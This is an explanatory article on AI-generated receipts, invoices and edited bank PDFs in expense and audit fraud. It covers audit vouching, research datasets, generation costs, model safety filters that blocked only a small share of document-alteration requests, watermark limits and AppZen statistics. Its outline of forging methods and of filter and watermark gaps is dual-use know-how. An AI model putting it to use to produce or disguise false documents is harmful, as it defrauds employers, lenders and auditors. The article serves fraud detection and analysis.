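# AI-generated receipts, invoices and other source documents in expense and audit fraud

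## What a receipt or invoice is supposed to prove

An AI-generated receipt is an image of a receipt that no merchant issued. Someone makes one by describing it to an image model, or by giving the model a photo of a real receipt and asking for a different total. Since 2024, image and language models have made false receipts, invoices, bank statements, payslips and identity documents quick and cheap to produce. Employees can use them to claim money from an employer, borrowers to get a loan, and companies to support accounting entries that an auditor will later examine.

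Accountants call the original records of a transaction source documents. An invoice is a supplier's bill, and a receipt is the seller's acknowledgement that the customer has paid. Many invoices and receipts now exist only as digital files.

People forged receipts and invoices long before generative AI. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, gathers fraud cases from investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. False expense claims featured in 13% of the cases, with a median loss of $36,000, and typically went undetected for 18 months, compared with 12 months for fraud of all kinds. Of all the cases, 39% involved creating false physical documents and 33% involved altering physical documents. These figures cover only detected frauds, so they are a poor guide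 to how many false receipts go unnoticed.

### A $100 dinner, from the table to the audit

Suppose a saleswoman in the United States takes a client to dinner and pays the $100 bill with her own credit card. The restaurant's till records the sale, the card company records the payment, and the waiter gives her a printed receipt. The receipt is the only one of these records she holds, and at this point she is the only person with any reason to read it.

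Both tax law and company policy determine what a receipt has to contain. An employer can reimburse an employee without treating the money as wages only if she accounts for the expense with the kind of records the tax authority would want to see. Under the IRS's *Publication 463*, the official guide to travel and meal expenses, she needs documentary evidence for any expense of $75 or more, and for lodging at any price. A restaurant receipt is enough if it gives the restaurant's name and location, the number of people served, the date and the amount. It doesn't have to give the reason for the meal, which she generally has to write down herself.

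Back at the office she fills in an expense report. The IRS treats 60 days as a reasonable time for this. She photographs the receipt, uploads the picture, and types in the date, the amount, the client's name and the purpose of the meal. Expense software commonly reads the figures off the picture and compares them with what she typed. From then on the picture serves as the receipt, and she may well throw the paper away.

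The report then goes to her manager, who is the first person other than the claimant to look at the receipt. The manager has no special skill with documents but knows things the receipt doesn't show, such as whether she was in town that evening, whether the client exists, and whether $100 is normal for her. But some claims never reach a manager, because software automatically approves those below a certain amount, as TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* points out. Channel Post MEA's *AI‑Generated Receipts Expose New Vulnerabilities in Corporate Travel Spend* cites data from SAP Concur, a large seller of expense software, showing that 15–20% of expense reports contain spending outside the rules, and attributes the vast majority of misfiled reports to honest error. A manager who notices something odd will therefore usually assume it is a mistake, which is usually correct.

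Approving a false expense claim does not make it true. Conventus Law's *Malaysia employment and industrial relations update* describes a Malaysian dispute over hotel receipts in which the court held that an employer's processing or approval of a claim did not lessen the employee's misconduct in submitting it.

Once the manager has approved the dinner, the accounts department reimburses the saleswoman and enters $100 in the ledger under travel and entertainment, with a reference number for the report and the picture. A clerk may open the picture to check the amount and the tax. After that, probably nobody will look at the receipt again unless an auditor picks that entry from the thousands in the ledger.

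If an auditor checks the expense, perhaps a year later, they open the picture of the receipt and compare the merchant, date and amount with the ledger. Auditors call this vouching, which means starting from an entry in the accounts and going back to the source document that should support it. AccountingTools' *Vouching definition* gives the example of checking a recorded sale against the shipping document. The auditor is the last person in the chain to see the receipt and depends on it most, because they were not at the dinner and have never met the client.

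Vouching mainly tests occurrence, the claim that a recorded transaction took place and belongs to the entity being audited. *The audit of assertions*, a study guide from the accountancy body ACCA, explains that the direction of the test matters. An auditor looking for unsupported entries starts at the ledger and works back to the documents. To find transactions missing from the ledger, the auditor starts from the documents and works forward, because a missing entry can't be selected from the ledger.

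### Checking a few entries to judge them all

A company with 40,000 expense entries a year will not pay anyone to vouch all of them, so the auditor uses audit sampling, drawing perhaps 100 entries at random and vouching each one. If four lack proper support, the auditor infers that about 4% of all the entries, or 1,600, have the same defect, allowing for sampling error. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition*, which uses "tracing" for this check from ledger back to document, says the auditor assumes that the results apply to the entire population of transactions.

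The auditor can make this inference only because the items were selected at random. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, also allows an auditor to examine every item, or to pick out particular ones because they are large, unusual or suspicious. Picking out such items is often a sensible way to find fraud, but the standard does not allow the auditor to project the results to the rest of the ledger, because the items were chosen for being unlike the rest.

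A random draw also prevents a dishonest claimant from knowing which receipts the auditor will check, but it doesn't help the auditor judge whether a receipt is genuine. In the example, each drawn entry represents 400 ledger entries, so an auditor who mistakes one false receipt for a genuine one lowers the estimate of bad entries by 400.

### Authentic, accurate, and for the business

An auditor who accepts the $100 dinner has judged three things, often without separating them: whether the receipt is authentic, meaning that the restaurant issued it and nobody has changed it since; whether its contents are accurate; and whether the dinner took place for a business purpose. The occurrence assertion concerns the third. The receipt's authenticity is only evidence for it and can mislead, because a genuine receipt can be for a personal meal and a fake one can be submitted for a real business dinner.

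After a business trip to Amsterdam, Szabolcs Fekete, a Citibank analyst who specialised in financial crime, submitted an expense claim that included two sandwiches, two coffees and two pasta dishes. By his account, the spending was within the bank's daily allowance of €100. The amount of food led his manager to ask whhe had consumed it all himself. He insisted that he had, but later admitted that his partner had shared some of the meals, which bank policy did not cover. According to the BBC's *Citibank wins case after sacking banker over two-sandwich lunch claim*, the dispute was about who ate the food and how he answered the bank's questions. He lost his claim for unfair dismissal. Checking the receipts for forgery would not have revealed that his partner had shared the meals.

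The names of the people at the table are a weak point in any meal claim because the claimant supplies them. Canadian HR Reporter's *Deceptive conduct in this manner can be enough* describes a Canadian worker who wrote two colleagues' names on a restaurant receipt and later admitted he had eaten with his wife. He still maintained that the meal was a business trip expense.

A receipt can be authentic but inaccurate. vLex's *Expense Claims And Disciplinary Proceedings* summarises a British case, *Brick Services Limited v Thompson*, in which an employee said he had asked a hotel receptionist to add £27 to his receipt to cover drinks that he had bought himself and regarded as a business expense. The hotel did produce the receipt, but the figure on it was wrong.

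A fake invoice can describe a largely real purchase, as in the Industrial Court of Malaysia's *Yum Kan Choong and Resort Villa Golf Course Berhad* (2024). During the pandemic a golf club needed standing thermometers at its entrances, and its marketing manager provided three. He then made up two invoices, for 165.80 and 330 ringgit, to get his money back. He said he made the first because he had lost the receipt for a battery costing 6.90 ringgit, and the second because he had missed the company's three-month deadline for claims. The suppliers, dates and prices on the invoices did not match his actual online purchases. By his own account, he had paid 345.60 ringgit for the goods on the second invoice, more than he claimed.

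The company maintained that the manager had first bought the thermometers for himself, and he agreed that this was true of one. But the thermometers existed and the club received them. An auditor would have been right to reject the invoices as forgeries but wrong to conclude that the purchases were fictitious. The court upheld the dismissal anyway, because an employer has to be able to trust a manager. It cited an earlier case in which an employee had lost her job for altering an invoice to get reimbursed for genuine purchases she had never claimed.

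Tax rules make the same distinction. According to the IRS, a taxpayer with incomplete records may still prove the cost, date and place of an expense with other documents or witness testimony, and its business purpose from circumstances such as the nature of the job. A cancelled cheque shows payment but does not by itself prove a business expense.

ACFE divides expense fraud along similar lines, into four types. A mischaracterised expense is a real purchase, often with a perfect receipt, that had nothing to do with work. An overstated expense is a real purchase claimed at more than it cost. A fictitious expense is a purchase that was never made; UTS's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) gives the example of a receipt for a business lunch that never happened. A multiple reimbursement is the same expense claimed twice. In that case the receipt can be authentic and accurate and the expense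 entirely for business, so only a comparison with earlier claims will expose the fraud. Image models matter most for overstated and fictitious expenses, because those need a false document.

### Why forging a receipt used to be hard

A genuine receipt can accompany a lie, but receipts still carried weight because they come from outside the company. The PCAOB's standard ranks evidence from a knowledgeable outside source above evidence from inside the company, and a restaurant has no stake in whether a saleswoman gets her $100 back. But the restaurant gives the receipt to the claimant, who passes it on, so its reliability depended on how hard it was to imitate or alter before it reached the auditor.

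The standard also treats original documents as more reliable than copies and digitised versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. For expense claims, the claimant does the conversion on their own phone.

In the crudest old method, which needed no equipment, a taxi driver or café owner handed over a blank receipt and the customer filled in the amount. This worked only in trades where people still wrote receipts by hand, and a suspicious reader could compare the handwriting.

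Altering a printed receipt used to take an image editor and some patience. *Receipt Dataset for Document Forgery Detection* (Martínez Tornés, Taburet et al., 2023) describes workshops in which 19 volunteers, mostly with a background in computer science, falsified 163 scanned receipts using software of their choice. They made most of the forgeries in two ordinary image editors, Paint and GIMP. They changed 455 separate areas, about half of them in the total or the payment details. In 353 of the areas, they copied a piece of the same receipt and pasted it somewhere else, for instance a digit from one price over a digit in another. This is an obvious method because the copied digit already has the right font and blur.

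Editing a receipt image also leaves traces. JPEG, a common image format, discards some detail each time a user saves a file, so a pasted patch and the area around it can have different compression histories. Martínez Tornés and colleagues built one of their test detectors on that expectation. Signs of tampering do not prove fraud, though. About half of the 988 receipts in the collection carried handwritten notes, highlighting or stamps, such as "staff outing" beside a restaurant bill. The researchers count a change as fraudulent only if the person meant to deceive and altered something that matters to what the document supports.

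A forger once needed either photo-editing skill or a paid online vendor, according to PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses*, which cites the *Financial Times*. There were also websites that generated receipts from templates after the user typed in a shop, some items and a total. Checkers could look for signs of these templates, and SAP Concur's *Fake Receipts 2.0* reports that earlier automated checks for fake receipts concentrated on the output of known generators.

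Companies had other defences, few of which depended on examining the document itself. In *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues list manual inspection, comparison with purchase orders and emails, and software rules that flag high amounts, duplicate entries or suspicious payment destinations. The judges in the Malaysian hotel case also looked for other evidence, expecting the former employees to produce the original receipts or call the hotel's staff to testify that the hotel had issued them.

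Thornton and colleagues also say that forgers used to be limited by their own skill, the time each fake took, and the difficulty of making convincing fakes in quantity. A $100 dinner hardly justified spending an evening matching fonts and risking a job, and a second fake receipt took much of the same work again.

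## How models produce a false document, and what their makers do to mark or stop it

Image models now match fonts in seconds, a task that used to take a forger an evening. Researchers have described three ways of making a false document with AI. In full synthesis, a model generates the whole picture of a receipt that never existed. In field replacement, a model redraws part of a genuine picture, such as the total. In native PDF editing, a model uses software to change the text in a genuine PDF while keeping its fonts and layout.

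A fraudster would choose among these based on what they already have. A saleswoman who never went to dinner needs a whole receipt. If she did go, and wants $180 back for a $100 meal, she needs only one number changed. If a hotel emailed her the bill, it was probably already a PDF.

Much of the published evidence on all three comes from overlapping teams that include Simiao Ren of Scam AI. The company sells fraud detection, so it benefits when forgery looks easy. It has released its false receipts and altered images for other researchers to examine, but not the full PDFs, which derive from a real person's bank and tax records.

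### Drawing a receipt from nothing

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used two OpenAI models to make the 935 fully synthetic receipt images in *GPT4o-Receipt*. GPT-4o first wrote the contents of a receipt for a given type of merchant: a shop name and address, eight to ten items with prices, a subtotal, tax and a total. GPT-Image-1 then turned that text into what looks like a phone photo of a paper receipt, with creases, uneven light and some background. The images cover 159 merchant categories, from supermarkets to petrol stations.

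When a model generates a receipt from scratch, it produces the whole image at once, so a checker can't look for a pasted digit or a patch with a different compression history from its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues found other flaws. Some receipts were blurred at the top and sharp further down, some backgrounds looked less real than others, and the address was occasionally a placeholder such as "Anytown, USA". The most useful flaw for a checker was that many bills did not add up.

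Suppose a text model writes a dinner bill with dishes at $24.00, $38.00 and $27.50. The subtotal is $89.50, tax at 8.25% is $7.38, and the total is $96.88. An image model then draws the bill, producing the prices much as it produces creases in the paper, by making them look right. If it draws $29.00 instead of $24.00, the price is still plausible and in the right font, but the dishes now add up to $94.50, which is $5.00 more than the printed subtotal.

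Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to the image model drawing the kind of numbers that receipts usually contain instead of calculating them from the items. They cite GeckoNum, a test of image models with 479,000 human annotations, which found systematic failures on numerical content. They also note that text models sometimes miscalculate, so a few of the bills may have been wrong before the image model drew them.

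Wrong sums therefore resulted from how the models rendered text. A forger's model would not produce them if it had correct text and copied it accurately.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-Image-2

OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, and users soon showed that it could make false documents. The Decoder, a technology news site, generated a bill from an invented "Decoder Bar" that itemised food, drink and tax, in an image with realistic shadows and creases. It also reported examples of false bank transfers, degrees and prescriptions.

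In April 2026 OpenAI replaced that line of models with one called ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its app and GPT-Image-2 for developers. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, lists dense text among the model's major improvements. The model also has a thinking mode, in which it can reason, search the web and use other tools before it produces an image. In this mode it could calculate a receipt's total and look up a real restaurant's address, but the card doesn't report any test of whether it does so.

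*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), which presents a detector for fake images, reports that pictures from the new model, *GPT-Image-2*, have cleaner textures and fewer of the small defects that older detectors relied on. A checker therefore has to pay more attention to whether the content and layout make sense.

Zewde, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Image-2 in the Wild*, collected 10,217 images that people posted on Twitter/X in the model's first six days. Software could read text in 82% of them, and those images had a median of 29 separate pieces of text, about as many as a restaurant bill contains. These figures don't measure how often the text was wrong, and they may be high because people trying out a model known for its lettering tend to ask for lettering.

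*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026), a study from just before the release, tested several publicly available families of image model, including Stable Diffusion, Qwen and Flux. The models could imitate the general look of an identity document, however, but not the structural and forensic details that an examiner checks, and Vinogradov concludes that people may be overestimating the risk. The result probably applies less to receipts, because governments design identity cards to be hard to copy, whereas a restaurant prints its receipts on plain paper with whatever printer came with the till.

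### Changing one number in a real picture

Field replacement changes the value of one field in a genuine picture of a document. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this to 4,061 images of receipts and forms in nine languages, usually changing an amount, a date or a reference number. The altered field covered a median of 0.9% of the image.

The other 99% is still the original photograph. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026), from a different research group, also reports that the layout, paper texture, background and camera blur all survive in its edited documents. An edited photograph won't have the odd backgrounds or placeholder addresses of a fully synthetic one, because the restaurant and the table are real.

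An image model changes a digit by drawing a new one to match its neighbours, so the edit also lacks the main trace of hand-made forgeries, a digit copied from elsewhere on the same receipt. Software can find such a copy because the two digits are identical. Any trace the model leaves in the pixels is statistical, and a person is unlikely to see it.

Arithmetic can still reveal the edit if only one figure changes. If the total on a bill goes from $100 to $180, the dishes still add up to $100. Wu and colleagues did not try to avoid such mismatches. They chose new values at random, so an amount might triple while the prices above it stayed the same. One of their published examples changes the period "2019/2020" on a form to "2319/2920", and another shortens a shop's return period from seven days to five. The collection is a good test of whether software can find redrawn pixels, but many of its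 documents would be unconvincing as frauds.

At the start of 2026, most image models could not change a number on a receipt well. Wu and colleagues considered seven systems and used two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Ideogram v2 Edit. Of the others, one drew neat digits but the wrong number, and another sometimes printed the words of the instruction onto the receipt. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 occasionally got the number right, but in blurry, overly bold type that failed the researchers' visual check.

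GPT-Image-2 came out two months after that paper. Researchers used it to make 3,066 altered documents for a second version of the collection, according to Scam AI's description of the data. The previous generation of OpenAI's image model had failed the researchers' trial a few months earlier.

### Editing the text inside a PDF

Bank statements usually reach customers as PDFs, which store text as characters with a font and a position on the page. Software can therefore change a name without redrawing anything, and the new text is as sharp as the original.

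Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, began with 47 genuine PDFs belonging to one of the researchers, from 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll companies. AI coding agents (language models that can operate software tools) used the team's own PDF editor to replace the researcher's identity with those of three invented loan applicants. The agents produced 134 acceptable false documents out of a possible 141.

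The agents changed names, addresses and account numbers but left amounts, dates and balances unchanged, so each invented applicant had a real person's financial history, in the bank's own typeface, with figures that still added up.

They were less consistent. On some statements, the last digits of the account number differed between the summary and the detailed pages. On some tax forms, the same applicant had different taxpayer numbers. Reviewers later judged 132 of the files. When the researchers compared these with the originals, they found that 23 contradicted themselves, another 78 contradicted some other file in the same application, and 31 had no such conflict. The original holder's name also remained in the bookmarks of some payslips and in two filenames.

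The researchers knew about the mismatches and left them in. These are bookkeeping mistakes that the method could avoid, so a checker should not expect them to keep appearing. Changing an amount, which Ren and colleagues did not test, would be harder than changing a name because one altered deposit affects every running balance after it.

A PDF also contains information that doesn't appear on the page, including which program wrote the file, when it was last modified, which fonts it includes and whether it has earlier revisions. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that learns what an issuer's genuine files normally look like inside and then looks for departures. The comparison must be specific to the issuer because an unusual feature may be innocent. For example, one of the two simulated issuers in the test adds a revision to every genuine file when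 signing it. This kind of check needs the PDF itself, so it can't be used if a claimant submits a photo of a printout.

### What a false document costs

By The Decoder's account, a convincing false document once took hours of expert work, and GPT-4o reduced that to seconds for anyone.

Wu and colleagues report that replacing a field takes under one second and costs about $0.01 per edit. At that price, the model fees for all 4,061 of their images would total about $41. Generating a whole new receipt with GPT-Image-2 costs more, at $0.053 for a medium-quality image, according to a third-party price listing, rgb.ir's *GPT Image 2*. These prices exclude failed attempts and the time spent checking the result, and that time may well be worth more than the fee.

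Ren and colleagues don't report a cost per file for native PDF editing. They paid three freelance loan reviewers $25 or $30 each to check packages of 42 to 47 documents. That is roughly 50 to 70 cents a document, about ten times the price of generating a new image.

The saving matters most for repeat fakes and small claims, which the work of editing by hand used to discourage. With a model, each additional fake receipt costs a few cents, whether it is for a $12 lunch or a hotel stay.

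### Refusals

Model makers can try to stop a false document before it reaches the user. OpenAI's system card describes checks at several points. A classifier, a program trained to sort requests, can refuse a request before it reaches the image model. A second model then checks the text and any uploaded picture, as well as the finished image before the user gets it.

OpenAI tested these checks with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden images. In ordinary mode, the model generated 3,112 images, of which 685 broke the rules, and the checks caught 658 of those (96%). In thinking mode, a smaller share broke the rules, 464 of 6,944, and the checks caught 87.5% of them.

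Those high rates may not carry over to receipts. OpenAI's examples of forbidden material for the test are violence and sexual content. The new risks it discusses are deepfakes of real people, places and events, and the card doesn't mention receipts, invoices or financial fraud. When researchers asked GPT-Image-2 to alter documents, OpenAI's filters blocked only around 10% of suspicious requests, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

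A likely reason for the gap is that a filter can detect violence from the picture alone, but can't tell from a picture of a receipt whether someone will use it for fraud. People have honest reasons to ask for a false receipt, such as a film prop, a training exercise or a mock-up for a shop's new till, and the picture would be the same in each case. The fraud happens later, when someone submits the receipt for money, and the model maker doesn't see that.

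The filters that did react to documents may have reacted to their contents rather than to the forgery. In the first AIForge-Doc study, Ideogram's safety filter flagged 83 requests, about 17% of those it received. Most involved receipts with real Malaysian business addresses and registration numbers, or forms with government content. Google's model completed every one of the flagged edits, so a refusal by one company has little effect while another company's model will make the same edit.

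### Marks that record how a file was made

Makers also add provenance marks to their models' output so that people can identify it later. The two main kinds are signed metadata and invisible watermarks. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file that names the tool that made it, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any change to the record. The usual format is C2PA, named after the industry group that created it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the image itself that software can detect. The best known is SynthID, from Google DeepMind.

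OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to images since 2024. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026) announced that the company was adding SynthID watermarks and a public page for checking images. Metadata can hold details such as the date and the tool, but it is easily lost. A watermark holds much less information but survives more handling.

Google opened its SynthID checker to everyone in October 2026. According to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026), the checker recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

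One of these marks on a receipt means that a supported AI tool almost certainly processed the image, but it doesn't establish that the receipt is false. OpenAI explains in its help pages that a mark doesn't show how much of an image its tools generated, or whether the model was editing something the user had uploaded. An employee who asked ChatGPT to brighten a dim photo of a real receipt could end up with the same mark as one who asked it to fake a receipt. An auditor who finds a mark has good reason to ask for the original.

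An auditor can infer very little from a missing mark, because ordinary handling can remove marks. OpenAI says that actions such as taking a screenshot or converting a file strip metadata, and that heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable. Zewde and colleagues had hoped to use C2PA metadata to confirm which of their images came from GPT-Image-2, but they found that Twitter/X removes all metadata from every picture on upload. In the sample result in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the checker finds an image's metadata but no watermark.

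Other pictures never had a mark that the checker could read. OpenAI's help pages exclude some older models that developers could still use, including GPT-Image-1. OpenAI's checker also looks only for the company's own marks, and *Beyond Natural Images* made false documents with several other generators and editors, including HiDream-O1-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit. Anyone with suitable hardware can run some image models on their own machine, where no company can require a mark.

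Genuine receipts usually have no provenance marks either, since a restaurant's till, for example, doesn't add them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 receipts were made with AI, and half of those still carry a mark when they reach the checker. The checker finds those ten, which leaves ten false receipts among the 990 unmarked ones. The share of false receipts has fallen from 2% to about 1%, so the check was worth running, but each receipt that passed is only slightly more believable than before. The ten that got through probably include those of the more careful forgers.

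This system mostly doesn't cover native PDF editing. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata to PDFs that its supported tools export, but in Ren and colleagues' experiment a separate editor wrote the files. A text watermark would not help, because it works by slightly shifting a model's choice of words over a long passage, and an account number is too short for that.

OpenAI lets developers send files to its checker automatically and free of charge, up to a limit that is an obstacle for companies wanting to check receipts in bulk. It offers higher limits to newsrooms, researchers and regulators, but does not currently offer them for commercial fraud prevention.

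### The laws that require marks

Since August 2026, marking has been a legal duty for many model makers in the European Union and California.

Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) separates the Act's duties for providers, the companies that supply an AI system, from those for deployers, who use one. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can read.

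An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable shortly before the duty was due to begin. Systems that went on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older systems had until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The later deadline applied to GPT-Image-2, which came out in April. The grace period has now ended, and providers that fail to comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

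The law does not prescribe one kind of mark. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that the European Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard and expects providers to combine several.

An AI-generated receipt is a synthetic image, so the provider's duty to mark it applies whatever the user intends. But the duty does not require employers to check for marks, and it does nothing to keep a mark on the image as it passes through phones and expense software.

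Small text edits are another gap. The EU's code of practice on marking, which OpenAI has signed, does not require watermarks in computer code or in text of fewer than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. A new name and address on a bank statement is perhaps a dozen words, well below that threshold.

Article 50(4) requires the person using the model to disclose a deep fake. The Commission's guidelines, as Stephenson Harwood summarises them, define a deep fake as AI-made or altered content that resembles an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appears genuine. A false receipt from a real restaurant might well fit that definition, but it is less clear whether one from an invented restaurant would. The distinction makes little practical difference, because someone who submits a false receipt to get money will not add a label admitting it.

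California's AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026, after an amendment postponed it from 1 January. It applies to publicly accessible systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make. They must also offer a visible label, but the user decides whether to include it, so a fraudster can leave it out. The text of the amendment, California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, describes a free detection tool that providers must supply for images, video and audio. It does not list text, so altering the words in a PDF appears to fall outside the act.

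The act will extend to some downloadable models on 1 January 2027. From then, websites that host them may not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required marks, according to Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law*. This could make unmarked models harder to find, but it will not change the copies people have already downloaded.

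## How common AI-generated receipts are, and what the figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on AI-generated receipts come from AppZen, a company whose software checks expense claims for employers. In March 2025, AI-generated receipts made up 0% of the fraudulent documents its software flagged. The share was about 14% by September 2025, a figure that the accountancy body ICAEW (2025) repeats from the *Financial Times*, and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. In all, AppZen counted 1,471 AI-generated receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies used to claim $148,143.

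These percentages are shares of the documents that AppZen had flagged as false. Expense fraud also includes personal purchases and duplicate claims, which don't need a false document. The PYMNTS headline *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) therefore overstates the result. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) more accurately describes AI as having become the most common way to fake receipts.

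The percentages also don't measure how common fake receipts are. If a company's employees submit 100,000 receipts a year and the software flags 100 as fakes, 71 of them AI-generated, those 71 are 71% of the flagged fakes but 0.07% of all receipts. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder and technology chief, Kunal Verma, calls fakes "an extremely small percentage of all receipts submitted by employees". Neither that article nor PYMNTS gives the total number of receipts AppZen examined, which is needed to calculate a rate.

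PYMNTS describes the 70.8% as based on the 1,471 receipts, but the two figures cover different periods. The percentage is the level in mid-May 2026. The 1,471 is a running total over 14 months according to TechFinitive, or 12 months according to *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (Thrift, 2026), a post on an accounting-software company's blog. Dividing 1,471 by 70.8% therefore would not give the number of fakes of all kinds.

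### About $100 a receipt

AppZen's totals come to about $101 per receipt, two receipts per employee and $851 per company. Generating all 1,471 receipts with GPT-Image-2 would have cost about $78 at the medium-quality image price quoted earlier.

Almost a quarter of the AI-generated receipts came from one customer, a Fortune 10 company (one of the ten largest in the United States by revenue). Thrift reports that 142 of the company's employees submitted 340 AI-generated receipts from 22 countries, more than AppZen found at its 25 European customers combined.

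| | All 174 companies | The Fortune 10 company | The other 173 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated receipts | 1,471 | 340 | 1,131 |
| Employees | 745 | 142 | 603 |
| Receipts per employee | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Amount claimed | $148,143 | $34,953 | $113,190 |
| Average per receipt | $101 | $103 | $100 |
| Average per company | $851 | $34,953 | $654 |

Some employees submitted far more than the average of two fakes. One, at a European optical retailer, submitted 45 across 15 expense reports. Another, at an Australian telecoms company, claimed $12,900 with 11 receipts. Those 11 are less than 1% of the receipts but almost 9% of the money, and without them the average falls to $93.

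The median fake receipt was for $32, according to Thrift. The half for $32 or less added up to at most about $23,600, or 16% of the total, so the other half must have averaged at least $169.

Older fakes from template websites averaged $182. The more expensive half of the AI-generated receipts may therefore be much like the fakes people were already submitting, and the rest may add many receipts for very small amounts. This is a guess, because AppZen's average for template fakes appears without a median.

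Treasury News Network also ranks India first by number of fakes and the United States first by value. Without knowing how many receipts AppZen checks in each country, a reader can't tell whether employees in India forge receipts more often or just submit more receipts to AppZen's customers.

### Whether employees choose small amounts to avoid review

Verma has an explanation for the low amounts. He calls AI expense fraud "deliberately sized to slip under most companies' auto-approval thresholds".

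The explanation is plausible, but the averages don't prove it. Lunches, taxis and parking are cheap, so an employee who invents one of these expenses will probably claim a typical price. Thrift points out that people who went to the trouble of using a template tended to claim more. AI takes less effort, so small claims are worthwhile even for someone who doesn't know about approval thresholds. Some employees also use AI to recreate lost receipts, and those amounts come from real purchases.

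A better test would compare false and genuine receipts at a single company. If the company automatically approves claims under $50 and forgers are trying to stay under that limit, many of the fakes should fall between $45 and $50 and very few just above, while genuine receipts should show no such pattern. AppZen's averages wouldn't show this because they combine 174 companies, which may have different limits. The Australian employee's 11 receipts averaged more than $1,100 each, which doesn't look like an attempt to stay below a limit.

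Small claims can escape review whatever the employee's motive, but the motive would affect what happens if an employer lowers its review limit from $50 to $25. Employees who had deliberately kept their claims just below $50 would start keeping them just below $25. Those who had simply made up a lunch would go on claiming similar amounts, and a manager would review any claim above the new limit.

### More fakes, or the same fakes made another way

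The rise from 0% to 70.8% partly depends on what AppZen could detect. In The New York Times' *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), the company describes two layers of checks. The older layer flags suspicious patterns, such as spending that is unusual for the time of day or the employee's role. The newer layer then checks the flagged receipts for signs that a chatbot made them.

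If AppZen improved the newer detection layer between September 2025 and May 2026, the AI share would have risen even if what employees submitted had not changed. The 0% figure for March 2025 is still probably close to the truth, since OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o only that month. The rise from almost none to a majority is also probably too large for better detection alone to explain.

AppZen's design also affects which forgers it finds. A false receipt on an ordinary-looking claim may never reach the second layer. That layer might look for the same waiter's name on several of an employee's restaurant receipts, which can only expose someone who has forged more than once. Verma cites a repeat-offender rate of 41% at a Fortune 10 company, but a method like this could make repeat offenders look more common than they are.

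AI might also have replaced older methods without adding any fraud. Thrift reports that template fakes fell from at least 95% of the flagged total to 29% in a year. Suppose AppZen had flagged 100 fakes in the earlier period, all made from templates. If forgers only switched tools, it would now flag 29 template fakes and 71 AI-generated ones. If all the AI-generated fakes were additional, it would flag 100 template fakes and about 242 AI-generated ones. The AI share is 71% in both cases, although the total stays the same in the first and more than triples in the second.

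Fake receipts were already common without AI. AppZen claims in an advertisement for a webinar that people created over 3.5 million of them in six months on the four largest template websites. Many may never have been submitted to an employer, but the number suggests that forging receipts was already easy with such sites.

If forgers had switched from templates to AI without submitting more fakes, employers would now be losing less money. One hundred template fakes at $182 each total $18,200, while 71 AI-generated fakes at $101 each and 29 template fakes at $182 each total about $12,400. The number of fakes would have to rise by 46% for losses to return to their earlier level. AppZen must know whether its total rose by that much, but readers can't work it out from the published shares.

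### What other companies counted

AppZen sells software for catching false receipts, and most of the other figures also come from companies that sell solutions to the problem. These companies can choose which figures to publish, and 71% promotes their products better than a fraction of a percent would. Their commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and Verma volunteered that fakes are rare.

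News reports, such as Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*, often put AppZen's 14% next to a figure from Ramp, a financial technology company that flagged more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices in 90 days. Ramp's figure covers invoices, not expense receipts. Ramp's AI software flagged the invoices, and neither Fox Business nor PYMNTS reports that anyone used AI to make them. A single supplier's invoice can be for tens of thousands of dollars, so $1 million could be a few dozen documents.

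IBTimes UK's *AI Tools Fuel Rise in Fake Business Receipts as Companies Lose Millions* reports that nearly 30% of finance professionals surveyed by Medius, which sells software for paying suppliers, had noticed a rise in fake receipts. This figure measures their impressions, which may reflect an actual increase or closer attention after news coverage. The same article cites Rydoo, an expense-software company, which said that only a small percentage of the receipts that break company rules are AI-generated.

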